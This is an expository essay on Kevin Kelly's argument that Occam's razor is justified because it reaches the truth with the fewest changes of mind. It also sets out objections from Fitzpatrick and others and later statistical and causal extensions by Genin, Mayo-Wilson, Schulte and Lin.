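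A more modest argument relies on the record of a single field. If theories with a certain kind of symmetry have done well in particle physics, a physicist has some reason to expect the next one to do well too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a fair test would also have to count the symmetrical theories that failed. The record is also mixed. Early in the twentieth century, physicists thought matter contained only protons and electrons, but they later had to add neutrons, neutrinos and two nuclear forces. In biology, Francis Crick warned that Occam's razor could be "a very dangerous implement".

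### Biases that wash out

The remaining defence does not depend on the world being simple. Someone who starts with simple theories and gives them up when the evidence requires it will reach the true theory in the end, even if it is complex. If the true law is a polynomial, for instance, the data will eventually rule out every degree that is too low, and the researcher will then stay with the right one.

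Kelly accepts theorems of this kind, and they do rule out some methods, such as always fitting a straight line or using AIC to find out which effects are exactly zero. But Salmon pointed out in the 1960s that many strange methods also pass the test. Kelly gives the example of a researcher who asserts some complicated theory until stage 1,000 of the inquiry and then switches to the simplest theory that fits. If the complicated theory happens to be true, the researcher may be right from the start. Kelly thinks that crediting a bias towards simplicity on these grounds is like crediting a flat tire with getting a driver to the office because the tire can be repaired.

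Salmon was responding to Reichenbach, who had defended induction as a method that would succeed in the long run if any method would. Schulte's *Means-Ends Epistemology* gives the standard criticism, that convergence is consistent with any short-run behaviour, however odd. Rudolf Carnap had a similar worry in 1945, which *Convergence to the Truth* (2024) describes as the worry that the long run might be too long.

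An initial bias for or against simplicity can take a very long time to wash out. Suppose two Bayesians want to know whether a mean is exactly zero, from readings with a standard deviation of 1, and both spread the alternative evenly from −1 to 1. One starts at a thousand to one in favour of zero and the other at a thousand to one against. If the mean is zero and the readings average zero, the second needs about 1.6 million readings to reach even odds. If the mean is 0.1 and the readings average 0.1, the first needs only about 2,100, but if both are 0.001, the first needs about 31 million. Which bias washes out sooner therefore depends on how small the real effects are, and nobody knows that at the start.

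### Too strong and too weak

Kelly traces these failures to two ideas of how a method could help find the truth. The first is that the razor should indicate the true theory from the evidence in hand. Kelly thinks this is impossible without assuming something about the world. For example, with 10,000 readings, a researcher using BIC will conclude that the mean is zero 99.8% of the time if it is zero, and 99.7% of the time if it is 0.001. A different method could detect the small effect more often only by rejecting a true zero more often, since the two means produce almost the same data.

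Under a weaker standard, the razor only has to be right more often than not across all the questions scientists face. Whether it meets that standard depends on how often the truth is simple, and a researcher who knew that would have the prior that Bayesians are looking for.

On the other idea, the razor need only lead to the truth eventually, so the method that waits until stage 1,000 is just as good. In Kelly's words, "pointing is too strong and convergence in the limit is too weak". Philosophers have mostly asked for pointing. In the slides *Simplicity and Scientific Questions*, Kelly and Genin complain that philosophers have conceived epistemic justification "too strictly", as a matter of showing that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Kelly wants a standard that a method can meet without knowing how complex the world is, but that the method with the thousand-stage delay fails.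 He looks for it in the route a method takes to the truth.

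## Kelly's alternative: fewest changes of mind on the way to the truth

Kelly explains the kind of help he has in mind with a story about a lost driver. A driver lost in a small town asks a resident for directions, and she points to the highway ramp. She gives every stranger the same advice, although she doesn't know where any of them lives. A driver who ignores her follows a road that narrows into mountain tracks, turns back, passes her again and takes the ramp. Kelly says the comparison came to him on a trip to Niagara Falls, when he got lost and asked for directions.

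The ramp may even lie in the opposite direction from the driver's home, so the advice doesn't indicate where home is. It helps because it spares the driver a U-turn. Kelly argues in *Simplicity, Truth, and Probability* that the razor likewise keeps inquiry on the most direct path to the truth without indicating where the truth lies.

In 1965, Hilary Putnam had counted changes of mind as a drawback in inquiry. Oliver Schulte, a philosopher and computer scientist who developed the idea with Kelly, used it to answer Salmon's objection to defences that rest on convergence alone. Salmon thought that only separate norms of rationality could tell an inquirer what to do in the short run. Schulte's *Means-Ends Epistemology* proposes instead to give the inquirer goals besides finding the truth, such as finding it with few changes of mind.

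### Counting effects

In the 2007 article, Kelly reduces theory choice to what he calls the *effect accounting problem*. An effect is something that never appears if it doesn't exist, but may take arbitrarily long to appear if it does. The list of possible effects may be infinite, but only finitely many will ever appear. At each stage a laboratory reports the set of effects detected so far, and an effect stays in the set once detected. The true theory is the set of all effects that will ever appear.

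A method responds to each report with either a finite set of effects or "?", which means no answer yet. It solves the problem if, however the effects turn out, it eventually outputs the true set and never changes its output after that. The problem has to be limited to finitely many effects because a result of Gold's implies that no method could succeed if there might be infinitely many.

Finding the form of a polynomial law fits this description. Suppose a researcher wants to know the law's degree and has instruments that keep improving. Each reading gives an interval certain to contain the true value, but no information about where in the interval it lies. Readings from the line y = 1 + 2x can never rule out a slight bend, as the curve-fitting example showed. If the law is y = 1 + 2x − 0.01x², straight lines will fit for a while. But once the intervals at x = 0, 2 and 4 have narrowed to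 ±0.01, no straight line passes through all three, and the bend has become an effect.

Detecting a bend of 0.0001 would require narrowing the intervals to ±0.0001. The researcher doesn't know how slight the bend might be, so no level of precision would be enough to rule one out. Once a bend has appeared, the same problem arises in choosing between parabolas and cubics. The surprises must eventually end, because every polynomial has a finite degree. The example uses no probabilities or model of noise.

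### Ockham methods and their costs

Kelly calls a method *Ockham* if its answer is always either "?" or the simplest theory compatible with the reports, which in this problem is the set of effects seen so far. He calls a method *stalwart* if, once it has accepted the simplest theory, it keeps it for as long as that theory remains the simplest. For example, a stalwart researcher who has concluded that the law is a line doesn't go back to "?" while no new effects appear.

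Neither property determines when to stop saying "?". A researcher may accept the line after five readings or five million, as long as they eventually do.

Kelly judges a method by how many false answers it gives before it settles on the truth, how many *retractions* it makes (occasions on which it gives up an answer) and when it makes them. Moving from "?" to a theory is not a retraction, since it only adds a belief. Late retractions are worse than early ones because other conclusions may by then rest on the false theory. Kelly says that one record is better than another only if it is at least as good in every respect and better in some, so he doesn't weigh the three measures against each other.

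Some philosophers reply that changes of mind are an inconvenience and have nothing to do with whether a belief is justified. Kelly answers by appealing to verification. A person can verify a claim if they can start by saying "no" and switch to "yes" when the proof arrives, so that they need at most one change of mind to reach the truth. Philosophers agree that it matters whether a claim can be verified. Kelly argues that it should also matter whether the truth is two changes away or three, since each change brings a person closer to a state that everyone agrees is valuable. The argument makes changes of mind relevant to knowledge, but it doesn't show that they matter more than, for example, the time a method spends without an answer.

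### Comparing methods level by level

In the effect accounting problem, effects that appear later could refute any theory, so a researcher may have to retract any number of times. The worst case over all possible worlds is therefore equally bad for every method. Computer scientists have a similar problem, because almost every program takes longer and longer on longer inputs, so they compare programs on inputs of the same length.

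Kelly replaces length with *empirical complexity*, the number of effects that have yet to appear. After two effects have appeared, worlds with no more to come have complexity 0, worlds with exactly one more have complexity 1, and so on. Kelly compares two methods by their worst-case performance at each level of complexity separately.

A method is *efficient* if, at every level, its worst case is no worse than that of any other method that solves the problem. Another method *strongly beats* it if that method's worst case is better at every level. Both comparisons are made from the present onward, among methods that have given the same answers so far. For example, suppose a researcher sleeps through the third particle in an experiment and goes straight from "two" to "five" when the fourth appears. The researcher may end up with no more retractions in total than an alert colleague, because missing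 the third particle avoided one. But judged from the moment of the guess onward, guessing a fifth particle is still a mistake.

### The theorem

Kelly's Theorem 1 concerns any method that solves the effect accounting problem, and any finite series of reports. From that point on, the following three statements about the method are equivalent:

1. It is always Ockham and stalwart.
2. It is always efficient.
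3. No other solution ever strongly beats it.

The proof imagines an opponent, whom Kelly calls nature, who decides when effects appear and tries to make the method retract its answers. At first the opponent shows no effects. The method must eventually answer "no effects", or it would never reach the truth in a world without any. Then the opponent reveals one effect, waits until the method accepts exactly one, reveals a second, and so on. After n effects, every method that solves the problem has retracted at least n times. A stalwart Ockham method retracts only when a new effect appears, so it retracts at most n times.

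If a method guesses an effect nobody has seen, the opponent withholds that effect until the method gives up and returns to the simplest theory, which counts as one retraction. The opponent then starts on the same sequence as before.

| Effects still to come | Most retractions, stalwart Ockham method | Retractions the opponent can force on a method that guesses an unseen effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
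| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| n | n | n + 1 |

A method that drops the simplest theory for no reason also makes an unnecessary retraction, and the opponent can then force the usual n retractions.

The row for one effect matters most because there the guess can be true. Suppose the readings so far fit a line, but a researcher announces that the law is a parabola. The law is a parabola, but its bend is very slight, and the readings fit a line for so long that the researcher switches to the line. A researcher who always refused to switch would never find the truth if the law were a line. When better instruments reveal the bend, the researcher returns to the parabola. The researcher's first guess was right but led to two retractions, while a colleague who started with the line made only one.

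The theorem depends mainly on counting retractions, because errors alone distinguish the methods only when no more effects are coming. In that case an Ockham method makes no errors and the impatient one makes at least one. If more effects are coming, the opponent can make any method keep a false theory for as long as he likes, so the worst-case number of errors is infinite for every method.

The timing of retractions matters for researchers who have already strayed from the simplest theory. Suppose the impatient researcher has announced the parabola and is wondering whether to go back to the line. Going back takes one retraction whether it happens today or next year, so if only the number counted, there would be no reason to hurry. Since late retractions are worse, the researcher should return to the simplest theory at once. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly add that a true belief isn't knowledge if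 someone could be made to give it up by seeing only true information, so delay prolongs the time without knowledge.

### What the theorem does not promise

Kelly concedes that an Ockham method doesn't do best in every world. If the impatient researcher announces a parabola and the bend appears the next day, the guess has saved a retraction. An Ockham method also doesn't have the best overall worst case, because the number of possible retractions is unlimited for every method.

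The third limit concerns averages, which Kelly works out in a footnote for the question of whether there is at least one effect. The Ockham method is to answer "no effect" until one appears. The rival method is to start with "an effect", switch to "no effect" at a fixed stage if none has appeared, and switch back if one appears later. Suppose the probability is 0.3 that there is no effect, 0.6 that one appears before the fixed stage, and 0.1 that one appears later.

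| Outcome | Probability | Retractions, Ockham method | Retractions, rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Early effect | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Late effect | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected number | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The rival has fewer expected retractions whenever an early effect has a probability above one half. If it waits longer before giving up, almost every late effect counts as early. The Ockham method therefore beats all rivals of this kind only if the simple theory has a prior probability of at least one half. But Kelly finds a hidden bias in giving simple and complex theories equal chances, and such a prior has the same bias. He concludes that Bayesians who care about expected retractions must either beg the question or side against the razor.

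This concession is substantial, as Sober's cornfields illustrate. Their average heights could hardly be exactly equal, and a researcher who is nearly certain that they differ should expect fewer changes of mind from saying so immediately. Kelly's argument is for someone who has no such probabilities, or won't rely on them, and who is willing to judge methods by their worst case at each level.

### Simplicity as a feature of the question

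The effect accounting problem assumes that experience has already been sorted into effects. Kelly's general definition of complexity drops this assumption. It starts with a set of possible worlds and a question, which divides the worlds by their true answer. A sequence of answers is *forcible* if, against any method that is sure to reach the truth, the opponent can find a world in which the method gives those answers in that order. "Line, then parabola" is forcible, but "parabola, then line" isn't, since a method can wait for the bend before answering "parabola". Roughly, a theory's complexity is the number of steps in the longest forcible sequence that ends with it.

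So simplicity depends on the question the researcher asks. Suppose the only answers allowed are "quadratic" and "linear or cubic". Mayo-Wilson and Kelly point out that "linear or cubic" is the simpler answer while the data look linear, but "quadratic" becomes simpler once the data show a bend. Likewise, if the question is whether one exact law holds, that law is simpler than its denial, however ugly its equation. This matches how statisticians treat an exact value as the null hypothesis and keep it until the data give them grounds to reject it.

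Counting adjustable numbers gives the same ranking in most ordinary cases, but Kelly thinks the count is only a symptom of simplicity. Suppose God reveals that every coefficient in the law is a fraction. The space of possible coefficients then has mathematical dimension zero, however many coefficients there are. But a parabola with a tiny bend would be just as hard to tell from a line as before, and the line would still be simpler.

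The definition also doesn't depend on how a laboratory encodes its data. If one laboratory records green and another records grue, the same worlds are possible and the same sequences of answers are forcible, so the two must agree about which theory is simplest. The slides *Evidence for Conservation Laws and Particle Families* report that minimising changes of mind selects "all emeralds are green" in one version of Goodman's puzzle. Suppose the rivals are that emeralds turn out blue from 2050, from 2051, or from any later year. Someone who conjectures green changes their mind at most once, while someone who bets on 2050 may have to switch to green in 2050 and then change again when blue emeralds appear.

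Under Kelly's definition, the razor's recommendations don't change with notation, but they still depend on which possibilities the inquirer takes seriously. If the only possibilities were "always green" and "blue from 2050", neither answer would be simpler than the other, and both laboratories would have to say "?" until 2050 to follow the razor.

Ties between equally simple theories are common. If the question is which powers of x occur in a law, the first measurements that rule out a constant may fit both a + bx and a + cx². An Ockham method must then wait for more data before choosing. A researcher who picks one anyway can be forced into an extra retraction, but Kelly notes that this loss may no longer occur at every level of complexity.

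*A Topological Explication of Empirical Simplicity*, by Kelly and Genin, presents a later version of the theory. It defines theory A as simpler than theory B if A could be true, and B false, in a world where no information would ever refute B. Popper had said that A is simpler if everything that refutes B also refutes A. On Popper's definition, adding "and Mars has two moons" to "all emeralds are green" makes the claim simpler, because the longer claim is easier to refute. On the later definition, the addition doesn't make it simpler, because the longer claim can't be true while the shorter one is false.

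Kelly and Genin also simplify the argument for the razor. They drop the levels of complexity and the counting of mind changes, and consider only whether a method ever returns to a theory it has abandoned, as the impatient researcher did in moving from parabola to line to parabola. They prove that any method that reaches the truth without such returns satisfies the razor. This argument is easier to accept than the one based on Theorem 1, because almost anyone would agree that it is bad to abandon a theory and come back to it when a direct route was available.

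### Random choices and random data

Theorem 1 compares only methods that always give the same answer to the same reports. In some games, players protect themselves better by choosing at random. Someone who always plays rock loses every time to an opponent who knows it, while someone who picks rock, paper or scissors with equal chance loses only a third of the time. So a researcher might hope to do better than the razor by making some choices at random.

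Mayo-Wilson and Kelly prove in the 2010 paper that randomizing doesn't help. A random method still has to reach the truth with a probability that approaches one. If n effects are still to come, the opponent can therefore force nearly n retractions on average by waiting to reveal each effect until the method is almost certain to give the simplest answer. If a researcher guesses an unseen effect with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise gives the simplest theory, the opponent can force an average of nearly n + 0.3. Hesitating at random also adds retractions. A researcher who flips a coin at every stage to decide between "?" and the simplest theory retracts a quarter of the time from the second flip on, or about 25 times in 100 stages, even if no new effect appears.

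Random data are harder to handle than random methods. In statistics, effects correspond to nonzero parameters, and a retraction is a drop in the *chance* that a method gives a particular answer as the sample grows. Kelly illustrates this with two quantities whose true means are 0.05 and 0.005. If the noise has a variance of 1, a researcher who uses BIC and has 200 readings of each has a 92% chance of concluding that both means are zero. At 10,000 readings, the researcher has a 97% chance of concluding that only the larger mean is nonzero, and at two million, a more than 99% chance of concluding that both are. BIC thus moves through the theories from simplest to most complex, retracting about once for each effect. Nobody can force AIC through the same sequence, but only because it isn't consistent.

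In 2010 Mayo-Wilson and Kelly had not yet proved the theorem for statistical questions. They expected the proof to be fairly straightforward for a single mean but much harder for several retractions, because methods that work on random data always mix simple answers with complex ones to some extent.

Sober doubted that the account could be extended to theories that only make observations more or less probable. One reason for doubt is that every sample is logically compatible with every mean, so "the simplest theory compatible with the data" would always be the same one. Kelly and Genin avoid the problem by restating the razor. A method satisfies their version at a tolerance of, say, 5% if its chance of giving an answer more complex than the truth never exceeds 5%. For a test of whether a mean is zero, this is the ordinary significance level. AIC fails at that tolerance, since it includes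 a nonexistent effect 16% of the time. They prove that a method must satisfy this version of the razor to avoid circles in chance of the corresponding size. They only conjectured the converse, that suitable methods without such circles always exist once one divides the question finely enough, and supported it with simulations.

### Causes that change direction

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2012) apply this approach to causal inference. *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* examines what happens to a conclusion such as "X causes Y" as a researcher who can't experiment collects more data.

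Suppose X and Y are strongly correlated, Z is correlated with Y, and X and Z appear to be unrelated. A researcher who assumes faithfulness will conclude that X causes Y, because if Y caused X, whatever linked Z to Y would normally link Z to X as well. A larger sample then reveals a faint correlation between X and Z, so this argument no longer holds. A still larger sample shows that a fourth variable, W, is weakly related to X but not to Y. By the same reasoning, the researcher must now conclude that Y causes X, even though the correlation between X and Y is as strong as ever.

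Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that no consistent method can rule out such reversals if the true model might consist of linear equations with normally distributed noise, or of variables with a finite number of values. There can be at least as many reversals as there are measured variables that seem unconnected to everything else. In practice there are always more variables to measure, so they regard the potential for reversals as endless. This result goes further than the one by Robins and colleagues, which showed only that no sample size guarantees a reliable answer.

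Some reversals are unavoidable when researchers infer causes from observations, but Kelly and his colleagues don't conclude that researchers should stop. They argue that the best methods reverse their conclusions no more than necessary, and that these methods prefer causal networks with fewer arrows. An arrow that the data don't yet require is like an unseen effect.

They tested four published programs on simulated samples from one network, with 100 trials at each sample size. In the true network X causes Y, but the coefficients make the programs likely to conclude this at first, then the opposite, then the truth again as the sample grows. CPC and GES came close to the minimum of two retractions, although GES reversed fully only after a small change to the coefficients. PC and FCI also went through the two reversals, but around a sample size of 10,000 there was an extra, temporary rise in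 how often they concluded that X causes Y.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson trace the burst to a shortcut. To save computing time, PC deduces some independences from others instead of testing them. In about a third of the trials, it therefore drew an arrow from X to Y when the data fitted the reverse arrow equally well and the two networks were equally simple. CPC checks before it draws the arrow. The theory has some practical use here, since it identifies a fault in a program that people use and explains why another program avoids it. But the network was designed to produce reversals, so the simulation does not show how often they happen in real research.

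Schulte, in *Three Applications of Means-Ends Epistemology*, reaches a similar recommendation for learners that receive a growing list of correlations. Among learners that minimize changes of mind, the one that settles soonest conjectures the network with the fewest arrows. There is no known fast way to compute that network when there are many variables, so a program may still have to take shortcuts.

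### Conservation laws

A conservation law in particle physics, such as the conservation of charge, assigns a number to each kind of particle and forbids any reaction that would change the total. Nobody has seen a proton decay, and physicists account for this with a conserved quantity called baryon number. But a reaction that nobody has seen may be rare rather than forbidden.

Schulte (2001), in *Inferring Conservation Laws in Particle Physics*, looks for a method sure to arrive at laws that fit every reaction that ever occurs. Under the strict method he recommends, if some possible conservation law would forbid an unobserved reaction, the researcher conjectures that the reaction is impossible and adopts a law that explains why. With n known kinds of particle, this method changes its predictions at most n times, and no other method is sure both to succeed and to stay within that limit.

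The limit comes from simple algebra. A physicist can write each reaction as a list of n numbers, one for the net change in each kind of particle. Any conservation law that allows two reactions also allows every combination of them. So a newly observed reaction can contradict the predictions only if it isn't a combination of earlier ones, and with lists of n numbers this can happen at most n times. Someone who assumes that an unseen reaction is possible may have to withdraw the assumption when the reaction fails to appear and then restore it later.

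Schulte also found that in certain circumstances a reliable method has to postulate undetected particles. Schulte later ran a program on data from particle accelerators. It found conservation laws equivalent to those of the Standard Model, the main theory of particles in physics, and indicated a hidden particle that is also in the Standard Model, the electron antineutrino. This shows that the approach can handle real data, but physicists already knew the answer, and any program with a well-chosen preference might have found it.

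### Against the objections to learning theory

The case of God's gift is not a problem for Kelly's account, because the account aims at the true theory itself. If God reveals that the law is a parabola, the line is no longer a possible answer, so the parabola becomes the simplest one left and an Ockham method accepts it at once. Following the razor in Kelly's sense never gives a researcher a reason to keep a theory they know to be false. The account also does not depend on noise, since effect accounting and the conservation laws contain no probabilities. The argument is the same whether nothing is random or the method itself is random.

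Kelly's account also handles arbitrary small classes better. By learning theory's measure, a class of two particular curves of degree 50 has a lower capacity than the class of straight lines. In Kelly's account, neither class is simpler. If the law is a line, precise enough readings will eventually rule out both curves, and if it is one of the curves, they will rule out every line. Someone choosing only among these possibilities could wait for the data to decide without risking a retraction. With lines and parabolas, by contrast, someone waiting for certainty could wait forever, and the account puts the line first. So it gives a reason for the ranking scientists use, whereas Sterkenburg's argument had to take that ranking from background knowledge.

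The drawback is that Kelly offers nothing like learning theory's error margins and sample sizes. A researcher using an Ockham method knows only that it will eventually reach the truth, and that no other method is guaranteed to do so with fewer changes of mind.

This matters most for the objection about action. Unlike a rule that merely predicts well, an Ockham method for causes aims at a theory from which a government could calculate the effect of washing everyone's clothes. But by Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's own theorem, the inferred causal arrow on which the calculation depends may reverse the next time the sample grows, however strong the correlation. Under Kelly's account, the government can determine which causal theory to accept for now, but not how far to rely on it. Fitzpatrick's main criticism is that the account warrants no confidence in the simplest theory's claims.

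## Objections to Kelly's alternative

Fitzpatrick agrees with Kelly that nobody has shown that simple theories are more likely to be true, and accepts that the theorem about retractions gives a reason to prefer them. But Fitzpatrick argues that this reason is too weak for the way people use scientific theories. The argument has four premises.

1. However well tested a theory is, endless rivals fit the same data and disagree with it about the future. Scientists reject these rivals because the accepted theory is simpler. This is Kelly's own view.
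2. People rely on accepted theories when they build bridges, prescribe drugs and board aircraft, and it is rational for them to do so.
3. A justification for preferring the simpler theory must therefore support some confidence in its predictions, though not certainty.
4. Kelly shows only that someone who prefers simpler theories will reach the truth with the fewest changes of mind in the worst case. That is no reason to expect the simplest theory to predict tomorrow's events better than any other theory that fits the data.

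Fitzpatrick concludes that Kelly's argument can't be what justifies the razor's role in science.

One of the examples is a theory that agrees with standard aerodynamics about every flight so far, but predicts that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. On Kelly's account, a researcher shouldn't accept this theory, because anyone who does may have to change their mind when the aircraft stay up, and again if they fall later. That is a good reason to conjecture the standard theory, but hardly any reason to expect that flying tomorrow will be safe. The account also lets the researcher put off having an opinion. An Ockham method can output "?", meaning no opinion, for as long as its user likes, so a researcher who was still undecided after a century of safe flights would be just as efficient as one who had accepted the standard theory.

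The argument follows Salmon's criticism that Popper could say which theory to prefer but not why anyone should trust its predictions. Salmon compared Popper's attempt to remove confirmation from science to an operation that would kill the patient. Kelly goes further than Popper by saying that researchers should believe the theories they select. Fitzpatrick replies that this belief is justified only as a means of reaching the truth efficiently in the long run, which has no bearing on whether the theory's predictions will be right tomorrow.

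The problem is serious for Kelly because he wants to build a general theory of justified belief, logical reliabilism, on the same foundation. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from an efficient method that is sure to reach the truth eventually. Unlike Kelly's theory, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's better-known version of reliabilism supports confidence in justified beliefs, because it requires a process that mostly produces true ones. The problem also extends beyond realists, because most philosophers who doubt what theories say about unobservable things still trust their predictions about observable ones.

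### Two replies

Fitzpatrick considers two replies on Kelly's behalf. One is that nobody has solved the problem of induction, because every attempt to show that evidence makes a prediction probable has failed to answer a determined sceptic, and that we should therefore settle for what we can prove. Fitzpatrick agrees that these attempts have failed but rejects the conclusion. He compares Kelly's account to a "solution" to scepticism about the external world that gives nobody a reason to believe they have hands.

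This objection seems right about logical reliabilism as a general theory of justification. It is less damaging to Kelly's answer to the original puzzle, because a researcher can have a good reason to try theories in a certain order without having a reason to expect the first one to be true.

The other reply is that Kelly's account can supply degrees of confidence. A Bayesian could choose prior probabilities that lead efficiently to the truth, then make predictions from the resulting probabilities. Genin and Kelly (2015) simulated something like this in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, for the question of which of two means are nonzero. A Bayesian who gave every model the same prior chose a model more complex than the truth as much as 20% of the time. Raising the prior on simple models cut this to 7%, and Genin and Kelly suggest doing so to avoid returning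 to abandoned theories.

Fitzpatrick answers that these probabilities are unsuitable for predictions because the researcher raised the prior on the simple model to avoid needless reversals, not to reflect a greater chance that it was right. If a 90% probability of a safe flight came from such a prior, a passenger would have no reason to expect nine flights in ten to be safe.

Another response is to reject the first premise. Fitzpatrick mentions Sober's view that when simplicity seems to decide between theories, the choice often rests on local background knowledge instead. An engineer could dismiss the theory about falling aircraft because of what she knows about air and metal. But her beliefs about air and metal have rivals of the same kind, which say that air or metal will change tomorrow, and Kelly could ask what rules those out.

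### Prediction without truth, truth without prediction

Kelly complains that learning theory can justify confidence in a rule's predictions even when the rule is false as a theory. Fitzpatrick raises the reverse objection to Kelly's account, which can justify accepting a theory as a step toward the truth but gives no reason for confidence in its predictions.

Suppose an inspector picks 10,000 past flights at random and finds no structural failures. Ordinary statistics then gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 3,300, without any theory of lift. This figure assumes that the flights keep coming from the same source, so it doesn't cover a new wing design, or tomorrow's flights if the failure rate is about to rise. Kelly's account avoids that assumption but doesn't provide a number.

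Combining the two approaches helps only partly. A researcher could use the razor to choose a theory and then estimate its error rate from fresh random cases. But the theory about falling aircraft would score just as well on every test carried out today. The test supports predictions about similar flights, and the assumption that tomorrow's flights will be similar needs separate support.

An engineer designing a new kind of bridge has no random sample of such bridges, so she needs a theory that remains correct in new conditions. She also needs to be confident in the theory before anyone drives across. Neither learning theory nor Kelly's alternative is enough by itself.

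### Whether retractions matter to truth

Besides comparing retractions with verification, Kelly has two answers to the charge that avoiding changes of mind is merely convenient, and Fitzpatrick reports both sympathetically. The first is that someone who never takes their conjectures seriously will never settle on a belief, and so will never reach the truth. The second is that many philosophers count a goal as epistemic, or relevant to knowledge, if pursuing it leads to true beliefs. Avoiding needless retractions meets this standard because it leads to stable true beliefs sooner, whereas choosing theories that are easy to understand does not.

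The philosopher Larry Laudan argued for a stricter standard in 2004. He concluded that rules like the razor weren't epistemic at all, because nobody had shown that they pick out true theories more often than false ones. Genin and Kelly think he despaired because he asked too much.

Their reply is fair, but not all retractions bear on truth in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes giving up a true theory for a false one, which is plainly bad, from replacing one false theory with another, which may do no harm. Kelly's original theorem counts both, while the later argument, about never returning to an abandoned theory, concerns the first kind.

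The later argument is therefore easier to defend as epistemic, but it supports fewer recommendations. Suppose every emerald is green, but someone predicts that the next one will be blue, and makes the same prediction again each time they are wrong. If they eventually settle on "all emeralds are green", every theory they dropped along the way was false, so they never abandoned the truth. The original theorem counts against this behaviour, but the later argument allows it. By the same reasoning, a researcher could predict that aircraft will fall tomorrow, then the day after, and so on for any finite number of days, so the most clearly epistemic version of Kelly's argument is the least useful against Fitzpatrick's example.

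### When no method is sure to succeed

Kelly's theorem compares only methods that are certain to reach the truth eventually, and Fitzpatrick doubts that scientists often have such a method. Even for the question of whether all ravens are black, such a method exists only if any non-black raven would eventually be seen. If a white raven could stay hidden forever, an ornithologist could see exactly the same black birds whether or not all ravens are black, so no method could be right in both cases.

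The same difficulty arises whenever two theories have the same observable consequences, so Kelly's argument doesn't help realists who use the razor to choose between them. According to Fitzpatrick, Kelly readily accepts this limit. In such cases, the razor can lead only to a theory that gets the observations right. A realist could answer that requiring a method to be certain to reach the truth is too demanding.

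Researchers meet this problem in practice. Some neuropsychologists infer which parts of the mind depend on which from how people with brain damage respond to tasks. In 1994 Clark Glymour showed that some rival designs of the mind would produce the same responses however many patients researchers tested. That year Jeffrey Bub showed that a reliable method for inferring the design exists if the connections between the parts satisfy certain restrictive assumptions. These results suggest looking for new kinds of evidence or defensible assumptions, which seems better advice than picking the simpler design.

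The philosopher Hanti Lin (2022) gives a more ambitious response in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, arguing that if no method can reach the truth in every possible world, a researcher should aim for the best that some method can achieve. For the raven problem, Lin proposes reaching the truth *almost everywhere* and never abandoning it once reached.

"Almost everywhere" here means everywhere except on a negligible set of worlds. Lin counts a set as negligible if any finite run of observations that fits a world in the set can be continued so that it fits none of them. For example, among the worlds in which some raven isn't black, there are a few in which the ornithologist never sees the exception. Those few form a negligible set, because after any finite run of black ravens the next one could still be white.

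An ornithologist who concludes that all ravens are black until they see a white one is right in every world where all ravens are black, and in all but a negligible set of the others. Someone who always answers that some raven isn't black is wrong in every world where all ravens are black. Lin proves that a method that reaches the truth almost everywhere and never abandons it must follow a kind of Occam's razor, and must not accept a hypothesis more complex than the data require.

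Lin's standard widens the range of questions to which Kelly's style of argument applies. But a set of worlds can be negligible in Lin's sense without being improbable, and someone who suspects that white ravens are hiding can assign those worlds as much probability as they like. The standard also doesn't help to settle whether we are brains in vats. For every possible course of experience, there is a world with a real environment and a matching world with a vat. A method that is right almost everywhere among the worlds with real environments is wrong almost everywhere among the vat worlds, so Lin's standard can't favour either answer.

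### Worst cases and ordinary inquiry

The proof of Kelly's theorem involves an opponent who reveals effects at the worst moments. An online post about the result, *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, drew the objection that this setup seems designed to make the razor win, and that we learn little from it about more typical situations. The reply was that Kelly wants to know in what sense the razor works, and can answer without assuming a prior that favours simplicity.

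Kelly uses the opponent only to find the worst case, so he doesn't have to believe that nature is hostile. An engineer can likewise design a bridge for the heaviest possible load without expecting that load. But the engineer does care about that load, and it isn't obvious that a scientist should care as much about the longest possible series of retractions. If a researcher has good reason to think that most effects show up early, guessing that an unseen effect exists can lead to fewer retractions on average, as Kelly concedes.

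Another commenter on the post raised an example that Kelly discusses. Suppose a device has released a particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. If the question is how many particles it will release in all, Kelly's razor recommends the number seen so far, so it doesn't support the obvious prediction that another will arrive in ten seconds. A defender of Kelly answered that the question could instead be whether the device *always* releases a particle on schedule. "Always" is then the simpler answer, because a missed particle would refute it, while no finite run of successes could refute "not always".

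That answer works, but it makes the prediction depend on which question the researcher happened to ask. Someone who only wants to know what will happen in ten seconds would have to choose the question first, and Kelly's account gives no method for choosing it.

In the notebook *Occam's Razor*, Shalizi likes Kelly's general idea but finds the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling, though he thinks these problems are solvable.

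### Random data

Sober's doubt concerns random data, which rarely rule out a theory for certain. Konstantin Genin, a former student of Kelly's, acknowledges in *Research Statement* that this is a common criticism of Kelly's approach. Nobody had extended the account to statistical theories when Fitzpatrick wrote in 2013, but Genin has since done much of this work.

The first step was to define verification from random samples. Roughly, a claim is verifiable if, for any small tolerance such as 5%, some method has at most that chance of accepting the claim when it is false, and a chance of accepting it when it is true that approaches one as the sample grows. The claim that a mean is not zero is verifiable in this sense, but the claim that it is zero isn't, because a mean close enough to zero would produce nearly the same samples.

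Genin and Kelly's *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017) proves that statistically verifiable claims have the same logical structure as claims that evidence can prove outright. For example, if two claims are verifiable, so is the claim that both are true. Kelly's later definition of simplicity uses only this structure, so it also applies to statistical theories. The paper also determines which statistical questions some method can answer in the long run.

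Genin then looked for a statistical version of the requirement to avoid needless retractions. *Dissertation Abstract* calls a method *progressive* if its chance of giving the true answer always increases with the sample size. Standard methods often fail this test. Suppose 80% of patients do better on a new migraine drug than on a placebo, and researchers announce a benefit only if a useless drug would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. Adding one more patient to the study can then lower their chance of detecting the benefit.

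| Patients | Successes needed | Chance of announcing a benefit if the drug is useless | Chance of announcing the real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 33% |
| 6 | 6 | 1.6% | 26% |
| 7 | 7 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 50% |

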